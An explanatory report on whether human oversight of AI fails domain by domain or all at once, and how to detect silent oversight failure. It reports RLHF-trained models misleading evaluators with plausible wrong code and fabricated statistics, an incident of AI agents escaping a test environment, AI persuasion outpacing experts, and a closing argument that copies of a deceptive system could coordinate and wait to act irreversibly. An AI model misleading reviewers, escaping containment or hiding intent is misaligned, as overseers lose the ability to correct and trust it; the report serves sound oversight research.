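# Loss of early warning if AI oversight fails in all domains at once

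## What staggered and simultaneous oversight failure mean

Oversight of AI is the work people do, alone or with tools, to judge an AI system's output well enough to reward, correct or reject it. Developers rely on it when they train AI systems, and companies and regulators rely on it once the systems are in use. As AI systems take on harder work, and more of it, people may lose the ability to check that work. The failure is staggered if they lose this ability field by field over several years, and simultaneous if they lose it in most fields within a few months. In a staggered failure, researchers and governments have time to learn what goes wrong in the first fields and act on it while people can still check the others. They would not have this time in a simultaneous failure. Few researchers have compared the two directly, so the comparison rests mostly on inference from related work.

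### Why so much depends on human judgement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. People compare pairs of the model's outputs and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this method relies on human preferences because a formula for a complex goal is extremely hard to write, but people can often recognise a good output.

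The method therefore works only as well as raters can recognise good output. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists this ability among the strong assumptions behind RLHF, and researchers seldom report testing it. *Expert Evaluation* cites a review in which most of the major RLHF papers did not report how much their raters agreed with one another. Some developers have another AI model rate output against written principles, but people still write the principles. Other tasks have a check that doesn't depend on opinion, such as a test suite for a program, but somebody still has to write the tests.

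Deployment rests on the same assumption. Most governance frameworks assume that a person can observe an AI system, evaluate what it does and intervene, according to *When AI Runs Itself* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Katten. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand what those systems can and cannot do. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that the Act is rather vague about how much understanding is enough.

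### How approval and quality come apart

Training against human approval involves three quantities: the true quality of an answer, the verdict of a human evaluator with limited time, and an automatic score that stands in for that verdict during training. Training raises the automatic score. If the score shares a weakness with the human evaluators, such as a bias toward confident arguments, their approval can rise too while true quality stays the same.

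In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks where they knew the right answers: questions about long passages of text, and short programming problems. They put two small language models through ordinary RLHF, then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. On programming, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right, is more informative. It rose from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming, and from 41.0% to 65.1% on the questions under one of the two reward models they tried.

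The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the wrong programs now tended to pass the three to five tests an evaluator would write, and their code was harder to read. Wrong answers to the questions came with better-constructed arguments and sometimes fabricated statistics. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often, which points to the training signal as the cause.

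These were seven-billion-parameter models and hurried judges, so the percentages are not error rates for professional reviewers today, but the mechanism carries over. Wen and colleagues could measure the gap because both tasks had an answer key. Many tasks have none, which makes the problem harder. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task fuzzy when it lacks clear criteria of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, but on others human judgement is systematically wrong. On those, raters penalise the mistakes they notice, training removes those mistakes, and the ones that remain are concentrated where raters do not look.

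Raters may also mark down correct answers they cannot follow, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out. Training then discourages good work that they cannot understand.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They found more code and fewer review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who has almost stopped looking at raw code. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work. Under the definition used for that figure, a person supervises and approves the output but need not understand it.

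### Failure without a hostile AI

Oversight can fail without any AI system working against people. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or stop checking because they trust the results. Losing the ability to judge AI systems' work is passive. Bowkis and colleagues assume that AI agents are not scheming, meaning that they do not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. They conclude that such agents could still produce safety research that passes extensive human checks but is catastrophically wrong.

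Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that reads a model's internal activity on their own models, whose misleading outputs nobody had intended. It did little better than guessing, though it had been almost perfect at spotting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. A developer could therefore pass every test for deliberate deception and still have reviewers who approve bad work.

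In real systems, oversight failure and bad behaviour are harder to separate. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the case that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. If that is right, weak judging and bad behaviour reinforce each other, because every cheat that a judge rewards makes the next one more likely. But oversight can fail before models behave this way, so a planner who waits for signs of hostility may miss the failure.

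### What scalable oversight research is for

Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. It aims to let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) puts it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) call for supervision that stays effective after AI systems reach broadly human-level performance, including where the systems know important things that their supervisors do not. In 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI's team on the subject, wrote that people would be unable to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so existing techniques would not scale (recounted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*).

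Most proposals replace one judgement that is too hard with several that people can manage. In debate, two AI systems argue for and against an answer and a person judges the arguments. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate AI systems with help from AI assistants that they trained the same way on easier tasks. Researchers use sandwiching to test such methods while experts can still grade the results. Ajeya Cotra proposed it as practice for harder cases to come. Non-experts get help from a model that knows more than they do, and experts who took no part grade the outcome. Bowman and colleagues tried a relaxed version, with answer keys in place of experts. On two sets of hard questions, people who chatted with an unreliable assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36 points.

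That is encouraging for a crude method, but it is still far from a working safeguard. The evidence for debate is mostly theoretical, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it premature to rank the main methods for AI agents in real use. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production. Plans for the next few years need to allow for the possibility that oversight fails somewhere before the methods are ready.

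### Domains, failures and dates

A *domain* is a field of work with its own tasks, experts and ways of checking, such as software, mathematics, law or AI safety research. *Oversight failure* is the point at which overseers' approval in a domain no longer reliably indicates whether the work is good. This can happen, for example, because the work is too hard, because it arrives too fast, or because reviewers have stopped reading it, and it counts as failure whether or not anyone notices. Because reliability can decline gradually, any exact date for a failure is partly a convention.

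The *critical domain* is the one in which nobody could repair the damage from an undetected failure. AI safety research is the natural candidate. Most fields correct their mistakes after encountering them, as car makers do with crash tests. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* expresses the wish that AI safety were like this, with problems showing up early and at low stakes. Bowkis and colleagues explain that it is not, because an overoptimistic safety assessment can lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The error need not be in any single result. Ten papers may each support the conclusion that a new system is safe, and each may be sound on its own terms, but if all ten share one doubtful assumption, together they are much weaker evidence than a reader would suppose.

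AI safety research, however, includes different kinds of work. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, some is normal science, where experiments and proofs settle most disputes, and some is conceptual, where people can do little except think about the question and have a poor record of reaching agreement. He puts much of safety research under normal science and is fairly hopeful about checking it. On that view, the critical domain is the conceptual part, and oversight there could fail well before it fails in the experimental part.

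Oversight failures are *staggered* when they come far enough apart for people to act between them. They are *simultaneous* when oversight fails in most domains within a period too short for people to act. *Warning time* is the time from the detection of the first oversight failure until oversight fails in the critical domain. *Response time* is how long people need, after detecting a failure, to get a fix working or a rule in force.

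Whether failures are staggered or simultaneous therefore depends on how quickly the people who have to act can respond. Failures a year apart are simultaneous for anyone who needs two years to respond, but they might be staggered for a laboratory that can change its review process in a month.

An example with invented dates makes this concrete. The dates are not forecasts, and neither is the order of the domains.

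| Domain | Staggered case | Simultaneous case |
|---|---|---|
| Software | January 2027 | January–April 2027 |
| Mathematics | April 2027 | January–April 2027 |
| Law | January 2028 | January–April 2027 |
| AI safety research (critical domain) | October 2028 | January–April 2027 |

If people detect the software failure at once, they have 21 months before the critical domain fails in the staggered case, and at most three months in the simultaneous case. Any delay in noticing shortens the warning. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law and bring it into force would be three months late even in the staggered case, so for that legislature both cases in the table are effectively simultaneous failures.

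### What disappears when the failures coincide

Simultaneous failure causes three losses. They are inferred from the definitions, and nobody has measured their size.

Staggered failure lets researchers study cases from one domain while experts in others can still test the lessons. In the staggered example, researchers can spend most of 2027 collecting programs that reviewers approved but that later broke in use, working out what the reviewers missed, and trying remedies. Lawyers can still judge legal work until January 2028, and safety researchers can judge their own work for nine months after that, so both groups can find out whether a remedy that helped with software also helps in their field. In the simultaneous example, broken programs also accumulate, but no domain is left where anyone could tell whether a remedy for software works there too.

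If oversight fails in every domain at once, evidence that could persuade outsiders is also lost. Before any failure, the case for acting depends on arguments about reward models and fuzzy tasks, which most legislators will not take the time to hear. A documented failure in a familiar field is easier to grasp. A briefing from the law firm Katten is a small example. It recalls the thought experiment of an AI system that turns the world into paper clips, which many observers had dismissed for years. It then describes an incident in which more than 1,200 AI agents broke out of a developer's test environment and attacked outside systems, and adds that recent events have made the thought experiment harder to dismiss. One law firm's briefing is weak evidence of how governments react. A sudden failure across every field might also be harder to ignore than a slow one, but people would have to notice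 it first, and by then oversight would already have failed in the critical domain.

Finally, simultaneous failure removes the chance to redirect effort. A laboratory that sees its software reviews failing in January 2027 can keep people in charge of its safety research longer than planned, and funders can move money and reviewers toward the domains where oversight still works. If oversight fails in all four domains by April, they all need help at once, and the specialists who might have helped elsewhere can no longer vouch for the work in their own field.

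## How to tell that oversight has failed in a domain

Staggered failures warn people only if somebody notices the first one. A *silent failure*, an oversight failure that nobody has noticed, could last a long time because reviewers who can no longer recognise bad work keep approving it. In the invented staggered example, people who notice the software failure at once have 21 months until oversight of AI safety research fails in October 2028. If they notice it in April 2028, they have six months, and oversight of mathematics and law has already failed. If they notice it after October 2028, the gaps between the failures have given them no warning.

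Reviewers need *ground truth* to find a silent failure, because they can't find one by re-examining their own verdicts. Ground truth is the correct answer from a source independent of the reviewers being tested. An organisation can get it by planting errors, waiting for events to reveal the correct answer, or paying better experts to work it out.

### Planting known errors

The test organiser takes work that independent checkers have confirmed as correct, puts an error into some of the pieces, and mixes them all into the reviewers' normal queue. The reviewers do not know which pieces belong to the test. The organiser counts how many planted errors they catch, and also how many correct pieces they reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Some months later, the organiser runs a second round with different errors, drawn at random from the same pool as the first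 so that both rounds are about equally hard.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers catch 180 of 200 planted errors in the first round and 150 of 200 six months later. The catch rate has fallen from 90% to 75%. Part of that could be luck. For two rounds of n errors each, with catch rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% interval for the fall is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

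With 200 errors per round, the margin is about 7 points, so the true fall probably lies between 8 and 22 points. With only 20 errors per round, of which reviewers catch 18 and then 15, the fall is again 15 points but the margin is 23. The interval then runs from an improvement of 8 points to a fall of 38, so the result doesn't show whether the catch rate fell. The organiser needs about 100 errors per round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 75%, assuming that the catches are independent. If five people review everything, one tired reviewer can account for many of the misses, and the real interval is wider.

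Whether a fall to 75% counts as failure depends on how many missed errors are acceptable in the domain. It is better to set that threshold before the first round so that people don't have to argue about it after the second.

The organiser also has to decide what counts as a catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, and experts checked that output. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI system was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right. Many seem to have noticed a problem and left their rating alone. The final verdict is the thing to count, because it is what reaches a training run or a customer.

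The test's main weakness is that somebody has to think of the errors to plant, and training against human approval tends to remove the errors that people look for. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators searched for code that would break on extreme inputs, and the trained model made fewer mistakes of that kind. A person who plants errors by hand will probably plant the older, easier kind, and reviewers may go on catching those while they miss the new ones. Planting real errors that earlier reviewers missed and somebody found later would partly fix this.

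On fuzzy tasks, experts may not agree that a planted flaw is a flaw. Planting flaws in single papers also can't test whether overseers would catch a doubtful assumption that ten papers share. A steady catch rate is therefore only weak evidence that oversight is still working, though a falling one is good evidence that it is getting worse.

### Comparing approvals with later outcomes

In many fields, reviewers' mistakes eventually come to light, for example when a program breaks, a court throws out a filing, or another laboratory fails to repeat an experiment. An organisation that has recorded each reviewer's verdict, its date and the AI system that did the work can then count how often its reviewers were wrong.

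The false positive rate, the share of wrong work that reviewers approve, is easy to confuse with false trust, the share of approved work that is wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users who saw an AI system's reasoning judged 64.5% of its answers correct, and 41.9% of the answers they judged correct were wrong. Customers care about false trust, but it falls whenever the AI system makes fewer mistakes, even if the reviewers have not improved. To assess the reviewers, an organisation needs the false positive rate, which also depends on how much of the rejected work was really wrong. Because nobody uses rejected work, the organisation will rarely learn this unless someone follows up a sample.

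Researchers can compare people's judgements with the correct answers without waiting if they already have those answers. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged AI answers to questions about digital circuits. On seven of the questions, the students marked an incorrect answer as correct in 68% of their judgements, based on the official solutions.

The best-known experiment of this type is by Wen and colleagues from 2024, though it is now mainly of historical interest because the models were so small. They sampled 250 questions for each task and calculated the false positive rate only on those that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so easier questions could not explain the rise. On the reading task, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second reward model, about as much as with the first. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors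 after the training, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be fooled in the same way.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later article in ICLR Blogposts, casts doubt on the cause. It reports that the training code cut the reading passages so short that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model did not see the passage, so the model could only learn to sound right. When the critics repaired one of the two reading settings and moved to a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again, the newer model learned little, but it did not learn to exploit the reward model. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original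 team replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from those trained models stands. It is now much less certain how often ordinary, well-run training has this effect, and the percentages are not a sound basis for predicting when oversight will fail. The experiment is still useful for detection because anyone who looked only at approval would have mistaken the result for progress.

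Institutions can make the comparison with their own records. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were on average less likely to be valid. Some ground truth is easier to get. For example, anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. Naito reports that about one in twenty papers that passed peer review at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI system had probably invented.

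This test is slow. If it takes a year to learn the truth, the results describe how reviewers checked an AI system a year ago, the developer may have replaced that system since, and there is a year less warning. The test also finds only errors with visible consequences. On its own, it is nearly useless for the critical domain, because people would learn the truth there only through the disaster that oversight was supposed to prevent.

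### Having better experts judge again

Much of AI safety research has no known correct answers to check reviewers against, and waiting for their mistakes to cause harm is too dangerous. The remaining option is to draw a random sample of finished reviews, including both approvals and rejections, and give the same work to a second group of reviewers who don't know the first verdict. This group should have more expertise, days instead of minutes, and access to the data and code. How often they reach a different verdict gives an estimate of the first reviewers' error rate. Sandwiching experiments use a similar gap between weaker and stronger judges, but to test methods of oversight.

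Critics took such a second look at a paper by Wen and colleagues that had already appeared at a leading conference. According to ICLR Blogposts, they became suspicious only when they re-ran the training and the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. Each corrected run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and the critics had the resources to redo only one setting.

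Costs like these keep samples small, and people take too much reassurance from small samples. If experts re-judge 60 approved pieces and find nothing wrong, the true share of bad work among the approvals could still be as high as 5%. To lower that upper limit to 1%, they would have to re-judge about 300 pieces and find no errors.

More time does not help much if the experts start from the AI system's answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested this in two studies that asked non-experts about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly. In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking with the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave.

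The second study gave people better conditions. Its 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, and some earned a bonus for every correct answer. After their research they were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Half of them also had a list of points to check, written by the model, but it did not help. Those with the list scored 73%, and the rest scored 74%. A comparison group of ten people who never saw the model's answer also scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study.

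The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the judges were not experts, so the figures do not carry over to professional reviewers, but the practical advice probably does. Experts who judge work a second time should reach their own answer before they see the AI system's. If they can't, they should at least see the case both for and against its answer. In the first study, people who read arguments for both sides did better on the questions that the model got wrong, though this result was exploratory. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* also found the least false trust among users who saw both the merits and the faults of an answer.

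Experts can re-judge past work only if someone has kept records of it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Of these, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution records, which an outsider needs to reproduce a run. Internal records may be more complete. If they are not, an organisation that begins to doubt its reviewers in 2028 will be unable to recheck the work they approved in 2027.

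The test works only if the experts are clearly better than the reviewers, and no record-keeping can fix this limit. When the work is too hard for even the best people available, they will approve the same bad work as the reviewers. Few verdicts will be overturned, and oversight will appear to be working. In conceptual research, a high rate of overturned verdicts is also hard to interpret, because good experts often disagree. Two experts should therefore judge each piece separately, so that their disagreement with each other provides a baseline for their disagreement with the reviewers.

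### Why better AI can make checking worse

Oversight may not get easier as AI systems make fewer mistakes, because people are bad at finding rare things. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students picked out cancerous cells from images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. They missed a smaller share when such cells were more common.

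Adding reviewers can raise the miss rate when the majority decides. If each reviewer independently has a probability p of catching an error, a majority of three catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. With p at 40%, the majority catches only 35%. In Epping and colleagues' data, the miss rate at 10% prevalence also rose as they combined more judgements. A rule that a single objection triggers a closer look would avoid the problem but cause more false alarms.

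The effect also complicates the planted-error test. In a field experiment on a platform for labelling medical images, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the ordinary work at 20% but varied it among the items with known answers, on which workers got feedback. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary work when half of the known-answer items were cancerous. Planted errors may likewise make reviewers more alert. That would improve their work, but a test with many planted errors would then overstate how well people review when no test is running. A realistic test has to keep planted errors about as rare as real ones. If one piece in a hundred contains a planted error, a test with 200 of them requires 20,000 reviewed pieces.

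The other reason is volume. In Naito's model, reviewers can keep up only if the number of pieces to review, multiplied by the time each one needs, stays within their available time. Otherwise, some pieces get no review or all of them get a shallower one. Better AI systems encourage people to submit more. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito's model is theoretical, and nobody has fitted it to real institutions.

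The following invented figures combine both effects. They assume that reviewers never reject correct work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces reviewed per month | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Pieces containing an error | 100 (10%) | 160 (4%) |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 90% | 50% |
| Errors caught | 90 | 80 |
| Errors approved | 10 | 80 |
| Approval rate | 91% | 98% |

A manager in this case sees fewer errors and a higher approval rate, and concludes that the AI system has improved. The system has improved, because its error rate has more than halved. But eight times as many errors now get through, and the manager has no record of them.

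### Signs that mislead

A steady approval rate is no more reliable than a rising one. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can mark both as bad. Voters marked both as bad 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had improved. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. The voters had become harder to please, and on pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

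Two large changes can cancel out and leave the approval rate unchanged. On Chatbot Arena, the answers got better while standards rose, which is harmless. But the rate could also stay flat if the work got worse while reviewers became more careless. Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift by measuring it on other unchanged models from the same month. A review team could do something similar by including the same set of old pieces in every round, provided that reviewers don't recognise them.

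The number of complaints is an unreliable sign of whether oversight has failed. The voters' rising standards suggest that users may complain more about a product that has stayed the same. A low number means only that few people have noticed an error, and the errors that matter most for silent failure are the ones that look right.

Agreement among reviewers is also weak evidence. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations. Reviewers who all use such cues will agree that a long, formal answer with many citations is right, even when it is wrong. Their confidence is no better evidence. Wen and colleagues found that after a model was trained with RLHF, readers more often said they were 100% certain that a wrong answer was right.

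## How to judge whether failures will be spread out or bunched together

Planted errors, later outcomes and second reviews can show that oversight has failed in one domain. A planner also needs to estimate how soon failures in other domains will follow, before there are any failure dates to extrapolate from. AI ability grows unevenly, and some work is easier to check, so failures could be years apart. But there are also *shared causes*, single factors that make oversight fail in several domains together.

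### Uneven ability

AI systems do some tasks far better than others that seem just as hard to people. In 2024, models that could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. Researchers call this unevenness *jaggedness*, a word that Mollick's *The Shape of AI* traces to a term he and his co-authors invented in 2023. If ability stays jagged, AI work should become too hard for reviewers to check in some fields well before others.

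The policy researcher Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives four reasons to expect it to last:

- **Verification.** Training improves a model quickly when a computer can score its answers, as in mathematics and coding. Nobody has a comparable score for business strategy.
- **Context.** A programmer can paste a code base into a model. A colleague of Toner's who manages research grants works with several awkward portals and outdated guidance, and has to know whom to ask for an exception.
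- **Adversaries.** A research team can use a model that is easy to trick, because nobody is trying to trick it. An army can't.
- **Physical work.** Some materials research already runs on automated equipment, but a chemist who builds and repairs his own apparatus is much harder to replace.

The last three reasons affect when a field starts to rely on AI work, and oversight can't fail before then. They therefore make staggered failure more likely.

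Easy verification can both hasten and delay the failure of oversight. In software, automatic scoring speeds up training, so AI work becomes too complex for people to follow sooner, but the same scoring helps them check it. In business strategy, AI improves more slowly, but people have weaker checks to begin with. These effects partly cancel out, so oversight could fail in the two domains closer together than the differences in AI ability suggest.

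Toner claims that the order and timing of new abilities matter even if AI eventually surpasses people at everything. Many people expect jaggedness to fade, arguing that once AI systems can do AI research, they will fix their own remaining weaknesses. Toner accepts that this may be right.

Jaggedness can also produce sudden change. Mollick describes bottlenecks, single weaknesses that hold back many uses of an otherwise capable system. For over a year, language models could summarise a book well but couldn't make good slides about it, because they had to build the slides in code. A better image generator from Google removed that obstacle, and presentations and other visual documents improved together. Mollick names memory as a remaining weakness and expects little warning when developers fix such problems. If poor memory keeps AI out of complex work in law, medicine and safety research, one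 fix could open all three in the same year.

### Measuring jaggedness

A planner who wants to know whether ability is evening out needs a measure of it. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose one. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of human scores. They cap the result, z, at 3 in either direction so that one extreme value can't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these values across N tasks:

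J = √[(1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²]

An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task. Morris and colleagues compare two Google models on a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the human average on both, by 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles, which gives an index of 0.91.

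The fall suggests bunching, but two tasks are far too few to establish it. The tests also have ceilings. A perfect score is about 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, so every model with perfect scores on both has an index of about 0.47, whatever its real abilities. Because of the cap, a model more than three standard deviations above the human average on every task gets an index of exactly 0. The index therefore becomes less informative as AI systems pass human experts, which is when oversight is most likely to fail. To judge whether failures will be bunched together, a planner needs harder tests and an index without the cap.

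Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they concede that a sufficiently advanced system might remove its own weaknesses. They also suggest watching a model's floor, the general level of ability that even its weakest skills reach. They hypothesize that a jagged system needs people to cover its weaknesses, whereas a smooth one may have little effect on employment until it becomes cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly in many jobs. Reviewers, too, could see little change before being replaced quickly.

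### Uneven ease of checking

Even if AI ability were equal in every field, overseers might keep up better in some fields than in others. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which one AI model plays the overseer and another tries to defeat oversight.

They measured general ability with Elo scores, a rating system from chess, taken from the Chatbot Arena website. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent H, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

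p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A player 400 points behind therefore wins about 9% of the time. The earlier finding was that an average model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023, which implies a gain of about 220 points in 15 months. At that pace, models would gain 400 points in a little over two years.

General ability doesn't translate equally into skill at every game. Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent in each game, then fitted lines to show how these ratings changed with general ability. They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and oversight succeeds only if every step does.

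| Game, in general terms | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% | The overseer improves, the opponents hardly change |
| Finding a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% | Both improve, the overseer faster |
| Finding hidden flaws in programs | 10.0% | Both improve, the opponent faster |
| Containing an AI system in a simulated scenario | 9.4% | The overseer improves, the opponent hardly changes |

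The highest rate is more than five times the lowest, but this exaggerates the difference because a judge who guesses wins half the debates, while random players almost never win the other games. Oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time, which is barely better than guessing, so nobody could rely on the overseer in any of the four games at a 400-point gap. If the games were domains, oversight would already have failed in all four.

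The different effects of general ability are better evidence for staggered failure. As models improved, overseers did better against their opponents in three games but worse in the one about programs. The effect also varied with the subject of a debate, since judges improved with general ability on three sets of questions but hardly at all on a fourth. These were simplified games between models that researchers had told to compete, so the results support the idea that ease of checking varies, but they can't be used to predict when or in what order oversight would fail in real fields.

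### Causes that act on every field

Some human limits are the same in every profession. Lawyers, programmers and biologists all read at roughly the same speed, can keep only a few things in mind at once, and lose concentration when errors are rare. Training a new expert takes years in any of these fields. Mollick cites a study in which an AI system reproduced and updated 12 medical evidence reviews in two days, work that would normally take about 12 person-years. The system screened more than 146,000 citations. Checking each one for a minute would take a person over 2,400 hours, more than a working year.

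Persuasion is another possible shared cause, because a persuasive AI system could win approval for bad work on any subject. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, then rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and stood to win up to £1,000. Debaters who returned for a second study were still 4.1 points behind after eight hours of coaching with the AI system that had beaten them. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders held on all ten issues.

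In another experiment, an AI system and professional fundraisers each tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

The most useful result for oversight is that the AI systems' advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to human speed and length. The systems normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

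These people were giving opinions on ten policy issues, which is different from experts checking work in ten professions. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up after five to ten months, although a reviewer who approves bad work may have no chance to reconsider. The AI systems' advantage was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). Experts would probably resist better than this, but nobody has shown by how much. If the volume of claims is the problem, limits on the length and speed of AI output might protect reviewers in many fields at once.

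Organisations without enough expert hours may hand some of the checking to AI reviewers, which can create a new shared cause. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share q of errors and that the correlation between their misses is ρ. Both then miss

q² + ρq(1 − q)

of the errors. With an invented miss rate of 10%, two independent reviewers together miss 1%. If the correlation is 0.5, they miss 5.5%, and if it is 1, the second reviewer adds nothing.

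*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. The study compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions and measured how much they agreed beyond chance. Adjusting for chance matters because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The study grouped models of similar accuracy and compared each with models from other developers, so the overlap does not come just from one company reusing its own work. The trend also held within individual subject categories.

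In a second test, nine AI judges marked answers from other models without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. One judge marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a rival as 67% correct, but on the multiple-choice version the small model scored 41% and the rival 51%. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

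The study suggests that a second AI opinion may become less valuable in many fields at once, just as people come to depend on it more. But the study is correlational, the models are old, and it doesn't show that oversight fails in different fields at the same time.

The last shared cause is the replacement of many narrow tools by one general model. Separate tools for reviewing contracts and proving theorems improve on different schedules. If one model does both jobs, a single release can make the work in both fields harder to check on the same day. Fields can still adopt the release at different times, for the reasons Toner gives, so when oversight fails depends on the users as well as the developer.

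### Whether similar systems would give a warning

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that similarity among AI systems makes a warning unlikely. He expected most organisations to use copies of the first advanced system because training a new one would cost far more. He also expected competitors to imitate the method that had worked. If the first system was deceptive and its developer missed this, the copies and imitations would probably be deceptive too. They could coordinate and wait until they were able to act together in a way that people couldn't reverse, in which case people would never see an earlier, clumsier attempt.

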